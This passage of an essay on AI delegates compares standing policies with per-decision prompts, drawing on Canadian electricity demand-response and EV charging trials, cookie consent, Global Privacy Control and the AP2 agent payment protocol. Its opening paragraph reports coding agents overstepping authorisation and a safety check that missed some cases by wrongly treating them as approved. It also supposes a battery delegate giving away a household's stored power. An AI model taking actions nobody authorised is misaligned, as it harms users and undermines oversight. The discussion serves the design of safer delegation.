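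An agent can also fail to notice that nobody has authorised an action. Anthropic's automatic check uses more than twenty rules, including ones on irreversible losses and changes to shared resources. In a test on 52 real cases of a coding agent overstepping, the check let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that the company examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A battery delegate could similarly take "be generous with the neighbours" as consent to give away the power a household had saved for the storm.

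That test measured all the rules together, so it doesn't show which was most useful. To compare triggers, a manufacturer could randomly assign each household one of the four triggers and limit every household to the same number of prompts. A week after each answer, the manufacturer would ask what the household now thinks the delegate should have done. The share of wrong policies that the answers corrected gives $r$, and the share of right policies that the answers made wrong gives $e$.

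### What the prompt should look like

A prompt that says "Stop sharing tonight?" above a large green "Approve" button makes the delegate's proposal the default. The manufacturer could instead show two equal buttons, "Share 20" and "Keep 20", and propose neither. As with defaults, it could estimate how many households go along with whatever is proposed by proposing "Share 20" to a random half of them and "Keep 20" to the rest.

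The prompt could also show the earlier policy, for example "In October you chose to keep sharing if one neighbour stops". This reminds an angry household of what it decided when it was calmer. The retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues gives some indirect support for showing the earlier choice, because students who saw their conflicting choices side by side often resolved the conflict. But the reminder may shame people into keeping a policy they chose before they knew what a free-rider was like. The prompt should therefore show when the household made the choice, and whether it had considered this case or only ticked a general rule.

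Showing the neighbours' losses gives the household information that its own bill leaves out. But a prompt that says only that each neighbour will lose 8 units pushes people towards sharing. "You keep 12 more, and three neighbours get 8 less each" states both the gain and the losses in one line. In the experiments by Grimm and Mengel and by Oechssler and colleagues, the instructions told every responder that a refusal would leave both players with nothing. Neither experiment compared these responders with people who saw only their own loss, or tested different buttons, so the results don't show how much displaying the other player's loss or changing the buttons would affect people's answers.

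The ultimatum experiments directly tested only one of these designs, the delay, and only with strangers who met once. In the battery case, the delegate could keep following the policy for the first evening and ask the household the next morning. A household that opens the app that night should still be able to stop the policy immediately, because its reason may be urgent and unrelated to anger.

The delegate also has to do something while it waits. Before the storm, holding units back for an evening keeps more options open, because the delegate can release them the next day but can't retrieve units the building has already used. Holding back no longer has this advantage on the last evening. If the reserve misses its target, the household can't make up the difference afterwards, so the delegate needs to ask a few days before the deadline.

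## What happened where settings and prompts were both tried?

Power companies, websites and payment firms have had to choose between a setting people make once and a question they answer each time. The power companies' problem is most like the battery example. When demand for electricity peaks, each household gains by running its heating and hot water as usual, but the grid comes under strain if everyone does.

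### One button to help or one to stop helping

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a 17-month experiment with a large Canadian utility. About three times a month, each household was notified of a three-hour "peak event" 21 hours ahead and again 2 hours ahead. Households that used less electricity than usual during the event earned money, normally from 1 Canadian dollar for a 10 percent cut to 3 dollars for a 50 percent cut.

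The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of three programmes and invited it to join. In the first, which was manual, people had to turn their devices down themselves. In the second, an electrician fitted controllers to heaters, water tanks or car chargers so that people could switch them off from an app. In the third, households got the same equipment, but the utility turned the devices down automatically unless somebody pressed a button to stop it.

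| Programme | Households that joined | Share of those invited | Average cut during events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 242 | 59% | 5.3% |
| Remote control through an app | 184 | 48% | 4.8% |
| Automatic, with an override button | 177 | 42% | 26.3% |

The app group and the automatic group differed only in what happened if people did nothing, yet the automatic group saved more than five times as much. Its members overrode the utility for just 4 percent of the devices in events, and 90 percent of those overrides were for thermostats. Doubling the top reward to 6 dollars made no detectable difference in any of the programmes.

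Fewer people joined the automatic programme, and those who stayed out may have been the ones most likely to press the button. Even if we assume that everyone who was invited but didn't join saved nothing, the automatic programme's average cut per invited household is much larger, at about 11 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the app and 3.1 percent for the manual programme.

The method of Goldin and Reck gives a rough estimate of how many decisions followed the default. Without any overrides, the automatic cut would have been about 27.4 percent. The app group's 4.8 percent cut is equivalent to its members choosing the full cut about 18 percent of the time. People overrode the automatic cut in another 4 percent of decisions, which leaves about 78 percent that would have followed whichever default was set. The estimate is rough because people in the app group could also make partial cuts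 or turn off other appliances, and the volunteers for the two programmes may have differed.

### Did people want the automatic cuts?

A low override rate could mean that people approved of the cuts or that they weren't paying attention. The app's records are weak evidence that they approved. In the automatic group, households cut their consumption by an average of 21.8 percent on event days when they didn't open the app and 24.6 percent when they did. If many people had disliked the cuts, those who opened the app would probably have overridden them and saved less. But people may open the app on days when they already want to save.

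A few households made large cuts by hand, but it took them a lot of effort. Among the quarter of all households that saved most, those in the automatic programme opened the app on 32 percent of days, compared with 54 percent in the app programme and 60 percent in the manual one.

At the end, the researchers also asked participants how often taking part had been worth their time, but only about the events they had noticed. The answers therefore can't show whether people approved of the cuts they didn't notice, and there were probably many of those under automatic control.

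*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 report by the consultancy Navigant, which found that up to 30 percent of households in programmes with direct control override their thermostats during events. This is much higher than the Canadian figure, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Navigant's figure counts households and the Canadian one counts devices in events. If every household had one device and overrode it at random in 4 percent of events, about 31 percent of households would have done so at least once after nine events. A manufacturer should therefore report both numbers, since a small share of decisions can involve many dissatisfied people.

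A lack of complaints can also mean that the system required very little of participants. In the pilot described in *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026), a controller could temporarily block heat pumps and water heaters. No participant reported unwanted temperature changes in the final survey. But on winter days the controller didn't lower peak load compared with leaving the devices alone, although it did better than an older system of remote switching.

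These trials don't show how people respond to free-riders. In the Canadian experiment, each household had its own random schedule of events and its own reward, so neighbours had no shared effort to free-ride on. People who rarely override a thermostat might well override a battery delegate that keeps giving to someone who gives nothing.

### Sensible settings that collide

Much of the same team, now including Erica Myers, tested a different choice with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. A transformer often serves fewer than a dozen homes, and a few cars charging at once can overload it (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*). The team put the cars into groups of about ten and treated each group as if it shared a transformer.

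Owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home during off-peak hours, such as from ten in the evening to six in the morning. Many cars let their owners schedule charging in advance, so off-peak charging is easy to set as a standing policy. Another 70 cars had managed charging. Their owners earned the same rate for charging at home at any hour, entered in an app when they needed the car and how full it should be, and let the app schedule the charging. They could press "Charge Now" at any time, but they lost that day's reward if they did. The remaining 62 cars had neither scheme.

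The off-peak reward cut home charging in peak hours by almost half and the overload on transformers in those hours by about 70 percent. But many owners now charged at the same time later in the evening, and the overload in off-peak hours rose by 133 percent. The highest demand on a transformer was 24 percent higher than in the group with no scheme. Managed charging cut the overload in peak hours by 66 percent without increasing it at other times, and the highest demand was 17 percent lower than in the group with no scheme.

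The owners who waited for the cheap hours each had a setting that made sense until everyone else used it too, like the households whose rules together emptied the building's reserve. None of these owners was being selfish or careless. An AI delegate told to "charge when it's cheap" could follow its instruction perfectly and cause the same overload. The managed system avoided the problem because it had information on all ten cars and charged them in sequence. Delegates from different manufacturers would have to share their plans to do the same.

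Managed charging also asked people for something they knew. An owner can easily say that the car must be ready by seven, but would struggle to say how much it should help keep the transformer within its limits. The battery delegate could ask for similar information, such as how much power the household needs overnight. But that answer would settle less than it did for the cars, because they were normally ready on time whatever the app did, while a household that releases 20 units loses them. Someone would still have to decide how much the household should give beyond what it can easily spare.

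Owners overrode only 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions. However, that figure leaves out owners who had already quit, and 20 of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, compared with nine in the off-peak group and three in the group with no scheme. Nine of the 20 left because a software problem disconnected their cars and the owners never reset their passwords. Without such cases, the managed and off-peak schemes lost similar numbers. Bailey and colleagues admit that owners who liked the scheme might have been more willing to reset a password, so some of those nine may have been dissatisfied too.

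The researchers later offered managed charging to people in the group with no scheme, along with a payment of 0, 75 or 150 dollars. Of the 35 who responded, 34 accepted, regardless of the amount, and 28 of those were still using it six months later. These people had already volunteered for a charging pilot, so other car owners might be harder to persuade.

### Enrolled without asking

In both Canadian experiments, people had to agree to take part. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a utility enrols people automatically, in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*. One group of customers could opt in to electricity prices that varied with time, while another group was on those prices unless they opted out. Opting out took only a phone call or a visit to a website, according to an earlier version of the paper.

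*Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021) estimates that more than 70 percent of the customers in its sample wouldn't have opted in but also didn't opt out. These passive customers still used less electricity when prices were higher.

That last result is surprising next to the first Canadian experiment, where volunteers with equipment that made saving easy mostly did very little. Price plans and occasional events differ in many ways, so both results can be right. But the passive customers show that someone can follow a default when signing up and still make active decisions afterwards. Their response doesn't show that they approved of the plan, because a high evening price gives even people who dislike it a reason to use less. If a landlord enrolled all four households in a sharing scheme, they might also adapt to its rules without having wanted to join.

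### A question on every website or one setting in the browser

Online tracking offers a comparison between repeated prompts and a single standing policy. In Europe, websites generally need people's consent before they use cookies for tracking, so visitors see a banner on site after site. The banner's design has a large effect on whether they consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues (2020) tested eight common designs with 40 participants. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the result fits other research on defaults and effort.

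Global Privacy Control replaces many of these answers with one. The browser sends every site a signal that the user doesn't want their data sold or shared. In California, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a valid request. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. A state law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027.

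The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025. People could express their choice through a machine-readable signal, which websites would have to respect, though media companies would be exempt. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least six months before asking again. Without that wait, a site could wear people down by repeating the question.

Others may not believe that a standing signal reflects a user's choice. In 2012, Microsoft switched on an older signal, Do Not Track, by default in a new version of its browser. Advertising groups argued that a setting chosen by Microsoft didn't show what users wanted, and told their members that they didn't have to honour it. The groups had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it had some merit. Some privacy-focused browsers now send Global Privacy Control by default, so counting the browsers that send it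 would overstate how many people have decided to refuse tracking. But many of their users may have chosen them because they send the signal, which is also a kind of decision.

Tracking resembles a social dilemma in some respects. A visitor who refuses it can still read an article that advertising pays for, and the site may lose income if everyone refuses. But data about one person can reveal things about others, so accepting may harm people who never agreed to anything. Visitors aren't asked about these effects, whether they use a banner or the signal. They can't see what others choose, so there is no equivalent of matching the neighbours. The conflict of interest carries over best to AI agents. The company that designs the banner usually profits when people accept, and a battery manufacturer that takes a share of the savings would be in the same position when it designs a prompt.

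### Approving one purchase or signing limits in advance

When an AI agent buys something, the shop and the card company need to know that a person authorised the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for proving this. Version 0.1 focused on purchases where the person is present. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases that the agent completes alone.

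Both kinds of purchase rely on mandates, which are digitally signed records that nobody can change without leaving a trace. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. Each can be either closed, applying to one specific purchase, or open, setting limits within which the agent can choose.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold sneakers that cost $199. If the buyer is present, the purchase goes like this:

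1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it.
2. A separate screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows the buyer the sneakers and the price.
3. The buyer approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and this signs both closed mandates.
4. The agent takes the payment mandate to the company that holds the buyer's card details and gets a payment token.
5. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks them against the cart and takes the payment.

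In the sample records, however, the buyer signed two open mandates and left before the purchase. One specifies the sneakers, a quantity of one and a single shop. The other allows the agent to pay that shop up to $200. Both expire after an hour. When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it signs the closed mandates itself. The shop and the card company then check them against the buyer's limits, and would have to reject a price above $200.

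Two of the safeguards would also suit a battery delegate. First, the agent has to tell the buyer what it thinks it should purchase, and the buyer has to confirm this before leaving. A household could similarly approve a few concrete cases before its sharing policy takes effect. Second, a shop that is unsure whether its goods match the limits can require the buyer to come back and decide. A neighbour could likewise ask another household to confirm its promise before relying on it, though this would again expose the household to pressure.

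### What a mandate leaves out

An open mandate can limit the shop, the items, the amount, the total budget, how often the agent pays, the dates and the means of payment. None of these standard limits refers to what other buyers are doing or to how a purchase affects them. According to UCP, a related standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects funds, so neither protects anyone else.

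In one of the documentation's examples, a fan tells an agent to buy two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If thousands of fans do the same, their agents will all try to buy in the first seconds, and people who shop by hand may get nothing, even if every purchase complies with its mandate.

Some consideration for others can be expressed as a fixed limit. For example, a diner could authorise an agent to book only one table instead of one at every restaurant in town. A conditional wish such as "don't hold more tables than other diners do" is harder to enforce, because the restaurant that checks the mandate doesn't know how many tables other people hold elsewhere. Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2 if they define the data and how to check it. A rule to match the neighbours' average would therefore be possible, as long as someone all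 the households trust, such as the operator of the battery's meter, supplies the figure.

A mandate would be harder to use to make sure that an agent contributes at all, because it permits a payment but doesn't require one. Its limits can include a minimum amount, but the shop and the card company check this only when the agent tries to pay. If a household authorises its delegate to release between 15 and 20 units and the delegate releases none, there is no transaction for anyone to reject. In a social dilemma, giving nothing is usually what the others are worried about. The household would need a separate alert for evenings when its delegate fails to act.

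AP2's documents are technical specifications, so they contain no evidence on how carefully people read an open mandate or how often they regret what an agent buys under it. A signature proves that the buyer approved a $200 limit but doesn't show whether they would have preferred to wait for a sale.

### Where the cases agree and disagree

In both electricity and online tracking, the outcome depended heavily on what people got if they made the least effort. The prompts failed in different ways. People in the Canadian app group could ignore a notice about a peak event, and most of them carried on as usual. Cookie banners get in the way, so people answer them, but their answers depend on which buttons they see. A battery delegate that sends a message every evening risks being ignored, and one that blocks the app until the household answers risks getting an answer that depends on the buttons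 it shows.

The cases also treat silence differently. Once a household had joined the automatic programme, the utility took its silence as agreement to each cut. European law doesn't accept silence as consent to tracking, and an AP2 agent can't spend anything until a person has signed. This is probably partly because some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A household that feels cold can press a button and have the heating back within minutes, but a buyer who regrets a purchase has to ask for a refund. Silence is also better evidence of agreement when the person accepted the general arrangement beforehand, as the Canadian households did and the automatically enrolled customers did not.

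There is less agreement on who should ask. The utility wanted people to use less at peak hours, websites want people to accept tracking, and each can make the answer it prefers the easiest to give. AP2 reduces this risk by keeping the approval screen separate from the language model, but it allows the same company to provide both, and that company could still word the request to suit its own business.

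Managed charging was the only design here based on the combined effect of everyone's choices. The price signal, the browser setting and the payment mandate each dealt with one person at a time, even where the problem arose because many people chose the same thing. Car owners had to give up control over the exact hours of charging to get that coordination, and most were willing to if they could still set the departure time and override the schedule.
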